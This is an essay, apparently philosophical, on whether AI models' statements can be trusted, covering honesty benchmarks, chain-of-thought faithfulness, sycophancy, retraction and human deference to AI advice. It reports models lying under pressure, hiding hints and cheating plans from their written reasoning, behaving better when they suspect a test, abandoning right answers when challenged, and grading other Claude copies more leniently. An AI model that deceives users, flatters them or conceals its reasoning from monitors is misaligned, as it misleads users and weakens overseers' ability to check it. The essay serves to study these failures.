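Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) offers a way to criticise a speaker without first finding out what he believes. Frankfurt distinguishes a liar, who must pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it, from a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true because he has another aim. His example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about how God guided the Founding Fathers. The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot, and isn't trying to deceive anyone about American history.

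In *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater apply the concept of bullshit to ChatGPT. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the system misperceives something, and they don't think "lying" fits either. In their view, ChatGPT's purpose is to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it, and it generates true sentences with the same indifference to truth as false ones. They call speech produced with indifference to truth soft bullshit, and call it hard bullshit if the speaker also tries to mislead the hearer about what they are doing. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, and think a case can be made that it also produces hard bullshit, depending on whether it has intentions in some sense.

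One objection to calling models bullshitters is that providers no longer train them only to imitate text. If training scores answers for correctness, the outputs come to depend on what is true, at least on subjects where the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones. Models also sometimes decline to answer, which a thorough bullshitter has no reason to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports a test of factual questions on 41 topics, without web access. The net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 0.57, with abstentions counting as zero. The model abstained less often than its predecessor, though, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

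Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that a model trained this way tracks the score, and tracks the truth only where true answers score well. Similarly, a salesman who is accurate because his customers check everything still doesn't care about accuracy. That seems right, but he serves his customers well until they ask about something they can't check. So the charge of bullshit is weak for a question about two common medicines, where training can reward the correct answer, and much stronger for one about the new medicine and the herbal tea.

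### Comparing a model's statements under pressure with its neutral answers

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) avoid much of the dispute about belief. They count whatever a model answers consistently without pressure as its belief, and then they put the model under pressure.

Each of their 1,500 test cases concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The testers give the model a human-written prompt that creates an incentive to state something false, for instance in a press statement. They also ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions to check whether the answers are consistent. If the answers are inconsistent, the testers treat the model as having no belief about that fact. Another model identifies the answer given in each reply. If the statement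 made under pressure contradicts the neutral answers, Ren and colleagues call it a lie. They score accuracy separately by comparing the neutral answers with the facts.

Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, the lowest figure among ten leading models. No model stated its own belief in more than 46% of cases, so Claude did not speak honestly in all of the other 73.4%. In the cases that were neither lies nor honest statements, the model was evasive or had no stable belief. The usual honesty score, 100% minus the share of lies, counts these cases as honest.

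Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). MASK was built to expose the mistake of inferring from a model's wide knowledge that it will say what it "knows".

Later results suggest that honesty depends heavily on how a provider trains its models. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished cases, scores range from about 42% to about 96%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3% when it reasons before answering. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses a more conservative version of the score and gives about 45% for Meta's coding model and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a study in which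 models of similar size and accuracy differed widely in honesty between families. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports that most of the seven newer models tested still fitted the old trend, but two were far more honest than their computing power would predict.

The improvement has been uneven. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest on MASK than the other Claude models it had released since Mythos Preview. When the instructions pushed it to, the model more readily wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, it identified the claim as false but went along anyway, partly because it judged the request "low-harm".

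Are these statements lies? An essay claiming that aliens built the pyramids doesn't mislead the person who ordered it, just as a ghostwriter doesn't mislead his client, though it may mislead later readers. Ren and colleagues write the intent to mislead into their scenarios and don't test whether the model has it. In about 12% of the leaderboard's cases the model has to produce disinformation, and in another 21% it has to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. The customer should care more about the 27% of cases in which the instructions privately give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. When Ren and colleagues averaged results across the models they tested in 2025, no kind of case had much better or worse results than the others.

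MASK also covers only false statements. A pharmacist who truthfully says "most people take these together without trouble" but leaves out the warning for people with kidney disease would pass the test.

A further worry is that a model may behave better when the prompt looks like a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis linked some concrete choice the model made to its internal treatment of the situation as a test, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely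 affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, high honesty scores for the newest models will be harder to interpret than the low scores of 2025, because a model has little reason to fake dishonesty.

### Do models give their real reasons?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text showed what actually produced the answer, users could learn how a model reached its answer, which they can seldom learn about a person.

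In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched its answer to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

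They also trained models on tasks that rewarded them for picking a wrong answer suggested by a hint. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six set-ups they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

People also give reasons for their choices that differ from the actual ones. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right and sincerely but wrongly explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. So a mismatch between stated and actual reasons doesn't prove that a model is hiding anything. But when a model answers "yes, at the usual doses" and adds a plausible explanation, that is weak evidence that the explanation produced the answer.

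Training can widen the mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating instead of writing code that worked. When they penalised it for planning to cheat in its written reasoning, it learned to leave those plans out but often still cheated. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked. A manager who punishes staff for admitting mistakes can likewise teach them to hide mistakes. The researchers advise developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's written reasoning. Anthropic reports a related problem with Mythos 5.1, which is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic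 treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Sycophancy

If the customer types, "I'm sure it's fine to take these together, isn't it?", the assistant may reassure her where it would have warned someone who asked neutrally. This behavior, known as sycophancy, can reasonably be called a learned motive to please, as long as "motive" means only a disposition that training strengthened because pleasing answers scored well. The clearest case is the GPT-4o update, whose training rewarded answers that users gave a thumbs-up.

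In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions that distinguish sycophancy from friendliness. The user must signal a belief, a preference or a view of herself. The reply must shift towards it. And the shift must make the reply a worse guide to the truth, for instance by dropping a needed correction or a sensible expression of doubt. If the assistant says it understands her worry and then gives the warning, it is only being polite. If she adds that her doctor has checked her kidneys, and the assistant becomes more reassuring, it has responded to evidence.

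By this definition, a reply can be sycophantic without saying anything false. Praising a weak business plan for its energy could count. This makes the definition harder to apply than a test of right and wrong answers, and Li and colleagues have so far tried it on only 48 examples. But it includes replies that build on the user's mistaken premise, which simpler tests can miss. It also includes giving way when a user merely objects, though not changing an answer in response to better evidence.

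The method behind MASK suggests a way to test whether a sycophantic model is insincere. If the model consistently warns about the combination when asked neutrally, and reassures her only because she sounded sure, it is behaving like a flatterer who knows better. If its answers change with the wording of even neutral questions, it has no stable belief to contradict. Either way, its agreement is poor evidence. If the assistant would have agreed with her whether or not the medicines were safe, Goldman's formula would multiply her odds by exactly 1, leaving them unchanged. She can avoid some of this sycophancy by leaving her own opinion out of the question.

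### Whose interests does the answer serve?

The customer can guess at the interests that might lead the pharmacist to mislead her, because they are mostly his own and she knows how shops make money. A model may have no interests, but its answers can still serve somebody else's. Some of the bias in its answers comes from whatever the graders happened to reward, which the provider may not have wanted. The rest comes from the aims of the provider or of the business that deploys the model.

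The quickest way to bias a model is to change the instructions that users don't see. In May 2025 Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change was so clumsy that users noticed at once. An instruction to mention one brand of painkiller slightly more often than its rivals would be much harder to spot, and a provider that sells advertising would have a reason to write it.

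Some providers look for such problems. Anthropic checks whether its models favour themselves or their developer, repeat the propaganda of governments with poor records on free speech, or follow instructions to deceive users. It also asked Mythos 5.1 to grade transcripts of bad behaviour, and found that the model was slightly more lenient, by 0.1 points out of 10, when told that another copy of Claude had written them. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and Goldman's figures on cancer-drug studies show why a hearer might want someone else to repeat the tests.

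Training can also build a bias into the model's ordinary answers, which tests of sincerity can't detect. Suppose a provider rewards answers that favour an advertiser's painkiller until the model recommends it to everyone. The model would name that brand both when asked neutrally and when under pressure, so MASK would find no contradiction and would score it as honest. The shop assistant who fell for the herbal remedy is sincere in the same way, and he still did what the sales rep wanted. A hearer can detect this bias only by comparing the model's answers with the facts, or with answers from a source whose owner gains nothing from the sale.

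The pharmacy chain may be easier to sue and may have tested its assistant on common medicines, but it has a plain interest of this kind, because it sells another box of tablets when the assistant tells the customer she can take both. She should therefore give more weight to a "no" from the assistant than to a "yes", unless the chain is so worried about lawsuits that it has set the assistant to advise against everything.

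## Can a model retract what it said or defend it when challenged?

The morning after he told the customer "Yes, at the usual doses", the pharmacist finds a warning he had missed. He rings her and says, "I told you those two were fine together. I was wrong, so please stop taking the second one." That is a retraction, and it has four conditions:

- The person who withdraws the claim is the one who made it.
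- He remembers making it, or at least accepts that he did.
- He withdraws it because of evidence.
- He can reach whoever is relying on it.

If a colleague had phoned the customer instead, the call would have been a correction, not a retraction, and the pharmacist might still think he was right. If he had backed down only because the customer lost her temper, she would learn nothing about the tablets from his change of mind. If he had only written the retraction in his diary, she wouldn't know about it and would still be taking the tablets.

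### Keeping score in a conversation

Brandom, whose account of assertion Sparrow and Flenady rely on, compares a conversation to a game in which every player keeps score of what each speaker is committed to and entitled to claim. When the pharmacist says that the two medicines are safe together, the customer counts him as committed to that claim and to whatever follows from it. She may now repeat the claim to her husband. If her husband objects, she can refer him to the pharmacist, who then has to give the reasons for it. Once the pharmacist retracts the claim, she can no longer refer her husband to him, and anything she concluded from that claim alone has lost its support.

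On the philosopher John MacFarlane's account, asserting a claim means committing oneself to justify it if someone challenges it and to withdraw it if it proves untrue. The pharmacist may have been right to say yes on the evidence he had, but he still has to take it back when he finds the warning. Many philosophers instead define assertion by a norm, such as the rule that one should assert only what one knows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, MacFarlane doubts that such a definition explains what an assertion is, since it specifies an obligation but doesn't explain what kind of act creates it.

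A customer who can't judge a pharmacist's answer may still have reason to question it. She may know things he doesn't, such as what her doctor said about her kidneys last year. She can also bring him another expert's objection and see whether he has an answer to it, which Goldman counts as a sign of the better expert. His response helps her only if it depends on whether he is right, so she learns nothing from it if he always backs down or never does.

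### Does a model recognise its own claims?

Within one conversation, a model can more or less meet the first two conditions, because it can refer back to "Yes, at the usual doses" and withdraw it. But it has no independent memory of having made the claim. If a programmer inserts a sentence into the model's side of the conversation, the model will usually carry on as if it had produced that sentence itself, whereas the pharmacist would deny having said it.

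An assistant may have no record of what it said in earlier conversations. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) report that a user told Microsoft's Copilot it had given a wrong answer "the other day" that cost the user $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and then asked what the topic had been, so it apologised without identifying the claim or establishing that it had made it.

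The notes that some assistants keep on their users can help with this. But if the provider has since replaced the model, those notes go to a model with different parameters. The new version can still reject the old reply, just as a new pharmacist can correct a mistake in her predecessor's file. This protects the customer's health as well as a retraction would. If the customer asks why the old version said yes, however, the new one can only guess.

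### Standing by a wrong answer

The third condition is that the speaker responds to evidence. A model can fail it by keeping a claim that it has the information to reject. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested how often this happens in three small open models. They asked questions that tend to draw wrong answers, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City." If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where Clinton was born. They used a wrong answer only if the model's replies to such separate questions contradicted it, so that the model in some sense had the information to reject it. Then they gave the model the original question and its wrong answer, and let it continue writing.

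The models seldom retracted their wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B did best, retracting 26% of its wrong answers to questions about people's birthplaces and professions. Olmo2 7B did worst, retracting 1.5% when asked to name a given parent's child. Most of the answers the models did retract were wrong, between 77% and 99% depending on the model and the type of question.

The models may have detected the mistake without mentioning it, or they may not have detected it while writing. To find out, Yang and Jia trained a linear probe, a simple detector that uses a model's internal activity to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, on 2,400 quiz questions unrelated to retraction. The probe was rather poor at telling which of the models' own answers were true, but much better at predicting which ones the models would take back. So the models seem to have treated their wrong answers as correct at that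 moment, although they answered correctly when asked separately.

Yang and Jia then altered the internal activity directly. When they pushed it towards the pattern for incorrect answers, the models retracted more than 70% of their answers, right and wrong alike, and when they pushed it the other way, the models retracted almost none. This is good evidence that the internal signal helps cause retraction. It also complicates the method behind MASK, which treats a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its belief. A model that contradicts those answers may be making a mistake it doesn't detect, like someone who calls a colleague by the wrong name without noticing, rather than hiding what it knows.

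Models got better at retracting wrong answers and keeping right ones when Yang and Jia trained them to, mainly because the internal signal came to match the facts more closely. Yang and Jia did not study reasoning models, which often write something like "Wait, no, that's not right" before they give an answer. Such a correction is useful, but it isn't quite retraction in the pharmacist's sense, because the user hasn't relied on anything yet.

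### Giving up a right answer

A model can also fail the third condition by withdrawing a claim without any evidence against it. In Laban and colleagues' FlipFlop experiment (*Are You Sure?*, 2023), ten models each did seven classification tasks. After each answer, a simulated user challenged the model with a phrase such as "Are you sure?", gave no reason to doubt the answer, and then asked for a final one. On average, the models changed their answers 46% of the time. Every model became less accurate, by 17% on average.

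*SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) tested how versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini responded when simulated users disputed their answers to mathematical and medical questions. Each rebuttal argued for the right answer if the model's first answer was wrong, and for a wrong answer if it was right. The rebuttals ranged from a bare contradiction to an argument with an invented citation. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, going from wrong to right in 43.5% of all cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%. Rebuttals with citations were the most likely to make a model abandon a right answer.

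Fanous and colleagues call all of these changes sycophancy, which seems too harsh when the user has supplied the right answer. The hearer mainly needs the model to tell good objections from bad ones. The invented citations succeeded in changing the models' answers, which suggests that these models often couldn't do so.

The same model can both stand by wrong answers and give up right ones. Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*, had models answer a question, receive advice, and answer again. The models were more likely to keep their first answer if they could see it than if it was hidden, even though seeing it gave them no new information. They also gave too much weight to advice that disagreed with them, compared with advice that agreed. These models are old by now, and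 newer ones may be better at defending their answers.

If a model gives way too easily, its change of mind is weak evidence. Suppose the assistant gets nine out of ten questions like the customer's right, so the odds that its "yes" is correct are 9 to 1. She asks, "Are you sure?" Suppose that this makes it drop wrong answers 90% of the time and right answers 45% of the time, so that it changes about half of its answers overall, much like the models in the FlipFlop experiment. If it now says no, the odds that its first answer was right are

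9 × 0.45/0.90 = 4.5 to 1.

The first answer is still much more likely to be right than wrong. Now suppose that a pharmacist is right equally often, and also drops 90% of his wrong answers when she asks, but only 5% of his right ones. If he changes his mind, the odds that his first answer was right fall to 9 × 0.05/0.90, or 1 to 2. (In either case she should check before taking both medicines, because a dangerous combination is far worse than a day's delay.)

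She could also ask the assistant for its reasons. Models are good at giving reasons, and a reason can be sound even if it played no part in producing the answer. But a model that has just changed its answer can usually defend the new one as fluently as the old one. If she can't judge the reasons herself, she would do better to show them to a pharmacist than to rely on how many the assistant gives.

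### Are chatbot apologies empty?

When a user complains, an assistant often withdraws its claim and apologises. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that these apologies are empty. They start from the philosopher Nick Smith's description of an ideal apology, which has twelve features. For example, the speaker accepts blame for something he is responsible for, commits to doing better, and feels sorrow or guilt. A bank's recorded apology for a delay has almost none of these features, and Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot's longer and more specific apology is no better.

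An apology can be genuine without meeting this ideal, so they give further arguments that chatbots can't apologise at all. To apologise, a speaker has to think of himself as the one who did wrong, whereas a chatbot says "I" only because its training text is full of it. An apology also involves a commitment to behave differently, and if a chatbot does better next time, that isn't because it had a change of heart. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, even if the complaint is unfair. A person who did that might be trying to smooth things over, but we wouldn't call the apology sincere.

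Magnus and colleagues also consider whether Mallory's idea of make-believe could make sense of a chatbot's apologies. They accept, for the sake of argument, that make-believe works for factual claims, which can teach a user about the world. But a user who imagines that a chatbot has apologised learns only more about an imaginary character.

The best reply is to accept most of this and point out that the customer needs a retraction more than an apology. "That answer was wrong, and you shouldn't take them together" would be useful to her even if it came from something that couldn't feel sorry. Magnus and colleagues also concede that a chatbot's apologies would give users information about the world if it apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it hadn't made one, though they present this as a possibility for better systems. The models that Yang and Jia tested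 came close to this in one respect, since their unprompted retractions were rare but usually correct. An apology that follows a complaint is much weaker evidence of a mistake, because the complaint alone may have prompted it.

But this reply doesn't justify an assistant's promise to do better. The pharmacist's promise to be more careful offers his next customer some protection. An assistant has no basis for the same promise, because a conversation doesn't ordinarily change a model's parameters. Designers would probably serve users better by having assistants state the correction plainly, without expressing remorse.

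### Correcting the record for everyone else

A pharmacist who gave thirty customers the same wrong advice has to call all thirty to correct it. When an assistant withdraws a claim in one conversation, it doesn't tell the other people who received it, and the next person to ask may get the original answer again. The provider often keeps records of conversations and could write to the people affected, as a car maker does in a recall. But to find every reply that made the claim, however it was worded, the provider would have to search a great many private conversations.

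Models can also repeat claims that their human authors have retracted. A journal can attach a retraction notice to a paper, but it can't recall every copy or everything other people have written based on it. Retraction may also take months. Science Chronicle (2025) describes a study in which the median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints, which researchers post before peer review, and 139 days for journal articles. A model trained on a paper before its retraction learns from it as if it were sound.

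According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the medical researcher Weikuan Gu and his team asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. Gu worries that people who read only the answer will miss the retraction notice on the paper. An assistant that looks up the paper each time could read the notice, but only if its software finds the right page.

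To remove a false claim from the model itself, the provider has to change the model's parameters, either by retraining it or by trying to edit a single fact. Meng and colleagues showed one way to edit a fact in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They traced a model's recall of a fact to particular parts of its network, then adjusted the parameters there until the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The same technique could replace a false claim with a true one.

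It is harder to change what follows from the claim. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen and colleagues tested 5,000 edits and found that the methods of the time often failed to update related facts. For example, if an edit teaches a model that Johnny Depp has a son called Jack, the model should also be able to say who Jack's sister is. When a person retracts a claim, Brandom's scorekeepers expect him to give up whatever he based on it, but an edited model may keep asserting the consequences of a claim it no longer makes. Even a perfect edit would be a correction by the provider, because the model doesn't withdraw anything when someone changes its parameters.

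### Complaints to European regulators

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have errors about them corrected. The Austrian privacy group noyb has used it to challenge false statements by ChatGPT. Its first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it couldn't correct the date, and that it couldn't filter the date from responses to his name without blocking everything else about him.

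In March 2025, noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. ChatGPT falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. It correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. ChatGPT stopped producing the story after OpenAI gave it web search, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model.

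A filter or a web search can stop a model from repeating a falsehood, which is most of what Holmen needs for the future. But neither corrects the belief of anyone who has already read it. A neighbour who had asked ChatGPT about Holmen before the change would still believe that he was a murderer. The regulation also doesn't fit models well, because it assumes that companies keep an entry on each person that they can look up and change. ChatGPT has no such entry for Holmen. It generated the story from parameters that also affect what it says about everything else.

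### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day. It did so because a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse) invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

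The model wrote the three papers, but OpenAI announced their withdrawal. Even if a model found the error, the company decided to withdraw them. Whether this counts as a retraction or only as a correction depends on whether OpenAI had made the claims its own. OpenAI's release announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, credits the results to "an internal frontier model", but the company published them itself and set up a procedure for revising them. Two months earlier, a spokesperson had said of a previous release, "We take responsibility for the correctness of these results", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). AGMAI, an independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on how to release the 722 papers, also holds that a company is responsible for its own decisions.

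So the company did retract, though it had committed itself to the papers less firmly than mathematicians usually do to their own. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to some of the papers, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Formalised results have a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The warning is more useful than the one under a chat reply, because readers can at least tell which group of papers to be careful with.

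OpenAI had excellent grounds for the withdrawal, because anyone who can follow the argument can check a sign error. A user's "Are you sure?" provides no such evidence. OpenAI also followed the error through to the two dependent papers, as Brandom's scorekeeping requires. It withdrew its claim to have proved certain results, which may still be true.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix proofs and correct statements, according to the Chinese news site 金融界 (*OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议*, 2026). A spokesperson told reporters that the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws any paper it can't repair. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, regard such repairs as normal in frontier mathematics research. The withdrawals and repairs together affected 17 of the 722 papers, or 2.4%. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, suspects that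 people will find more errors. One day is very fast compared with the median of 29 days for preprints, but the errors that people catch on the first day are bound to be the ones that are quick to find.

The company could also reach at least some of the people who relied on the papers, because it attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn manuscript, where anyone who goes back to the paper will see it. The chat reply to the customer has no public page where a correction could appear.

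Getting anyone to defend the papers is harder. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist, read the manuscripts on the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem she works on. 金融界 reports that she found them full of incomprehensible constructions and vaguely worded steps. She could have asked a colleague who had written them what a step meant, but she can't question an unreleased model. OpenAI posted 722 papers in a day, so its staff are unlikely to have mastered them all. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

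Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, and for these a computer check largely replaces a defence by the author. Lean would reject a proof with a sign error, so a reader who doubts a step doesn't need the author to explain it. She only has to check that the formal statement means what she thinks it means. For the rest, she has to work through the argument herself or find another mathematician who will.

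## How far do people defer to models, and what do they take into account?

The customer with two boxes of tablets can't check the assistant's answer step by step, as a mathematician can check one of OpenAI's proofs, so she has to decide how much weight to give its "Yes, at the usual doses". She has made decisions like this about people all her life, but the habits she uses on them may not suit a chat assistant. She also may not care, or even know, that the assistant faces no consequences if it is wrong.

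### What people notice about human speakers

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against accidental and deliberate misinformation. They think the greater danger is that a speaker is dishonest rather than incompetent, because other people's interests often overlap with ours but rarely match them exactly. A customer who discounts a salesman's praise of an expensive face cream is being vigilant, though she may be bad at it. Critics doubt that people catch enough liars for this kind of vigilance to make much difference.

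Children start keeping track of speakers' accuracy early. In experiments that the psychologists Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris published in 2005, preschoolers watched one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. The adults then gave conflicting names for an object the children didn't know. Four-year-olds tended to believe the adult who had been right before, but three-year-olds did not. Both age groups preferred a speaker who had shown knowledge to one who had said they didn't know.

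With adults, psychologists usually ask for an estimate, provide some advice, and then ask for a second estimate. They calculate the

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If the customer guesses that her cold will last 6 days, a friend says 10, and she settles on 8, the weight is 2/4 = 0.5. It would be 0 if she ignored the friend and 1 if she adopted his figure.

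*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. So people take an adviser's competence into account, but they mostly prefer their own opinion. *Advice taking in medical decision making*, a review of research on doctors and patients, describes this preference as one of the most consistent findings in the field.

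### Three meanings of "trust"

Studies of machine advice often say that they measure trust, but they measure at least three things:

- Stated trust is what people say about an adviser or a piece of advice, for instance how confident they would feel acting on it.
- Change of answer is how far people move towards the advice, whether or not it is right.
- Change of answer when the advice is wrong is how often people give up a better answer, or stop looking for one, because of bad advice.

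People's ratings of an assistant don't always match whether they follow its advice. The customer might rate the assistant three out of five and still take the tablets. Following advice most of the time may also be sensible if the adviser is nearly always right. To find out whether people can tell good advice from bad, a study has to give them both and compare how often they follow each.

### Machine advice before chatbots

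Much of the older research concerns statistical formulas that make predictions. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) asked people to predict how well real business students had done, based on their application files. A statistical model made the same predictions more accurately. Before choosing whether their own or the model's predictions would determine their cash bonus, some participants saw the results of 15 of the model's predictions, some saw the results of their own, some saw both, and some neither.

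Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on the model, because they had seen it make mistakes. This held even for those who had seen it outperform the human forecaster. Across five studies, 610 of the 741 participants who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Seeing the human forecaster's results did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human, although the human's errors were larger.

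In most of the studies usually summarised as showing that people forgive a person's mistakes but not a machine's, the person was the participant, and we may simply be lenient with ourselves. In the one study that used somebody else's predictions, confidence fell in both the model and the human. On a five-point scale, people who had seen only the model's results had 0.44 points less confidence in it than people who had seen no results, and people who had seen only the human's results had 0.32 points less confidence in the human. People still judged the model more harshly, considering that it made smaller errors, but the gap in confidence is not large.

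In the 2015 paper, participants who hadn't seen the model make mistakes mostly preferred it to a human forecaster. Logg, Minson and Moore point this out in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) and complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as if it had found a general dislike of algorithms. In one of their own experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received the advice "163 pounds", which was one pound too low. Some were told that the figure came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged people's guesses.

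The average weight on advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore move to 152 on the algorithm's advice, but only to 149 on the people's. Logg and colleagues found the same preference when participants predicted the popularity of songs or how attractive someone would find a potential partner. This preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

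The two papers are compatible. People trust a machine a good deal at first, and somewhat less once they see it make mistakes. If so, the main question for the customer is whether she would ever find out that the assistant had been wrong.

### What the later meta-analyses found

MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Xin Qin and colleagues of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. Qin and colleagues found that people prefer AI to a human only if they think both that the AI is more capable and that the decision doesn't need to be tailored to them. Patients often want a human doctor to check for skin cancer, even if an AI system is more accurate, because they feel their own case is special.

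Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers two decades of experiments with 76,142 people. It found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations, which means roughly that the typical response to the alternative was more favourable than 58% of the responses to AI. The aversion has shrunk over time, and in the most recent years it was close to zero for judgments of competence. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, so some of it may come from how researchers set up their experiments.

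The results also depend on what participants have to do. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, the American Marketing Association's summary of a third meta-analysis, reports no significant difference between human and AI advice when people only rate the content. When they have to decide whether to follow the advice, they generally prefer a human's, though less strongly if the decision matters little to them. Qin and colleagues likewise found more favourable responses to AI in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour.

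People don't always change their answers more when advice comes from a source they prefer. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) describes two experiments in which people forecast political events and could ask for advice. They tended to choose advice that combined human and algorithmic input when it was available, but they revised their forecasts to the same extent whichever source they chose. When they had to pay for advice, they were more selective about asking for it, and their accuracy improved more when they did ask.

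Much of this literature is therefore about a choice that the user of a chat assistant has already made. A user who prefers pharmacists in principle may still open the assistant at eleven at night, and how she treats its answer is a separate question.

### Following an assistant's wrong answers

The clearest evidence comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, in which Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question in the test has a tempting wrong answer. In the original test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

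In the first of three experiments, 359 people solved puzzles in a laboratory. A third of them worked alone, and the rest could consult a chat assistant on each puzzle. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the assistant to give the right answer to some puzzles and to state the tempting wrong answer confidently for others. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who could consult the assistant got 71.0% right when it was set to give the correct answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one.

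Participants opened the AI chat on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of the AI's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out themselves.

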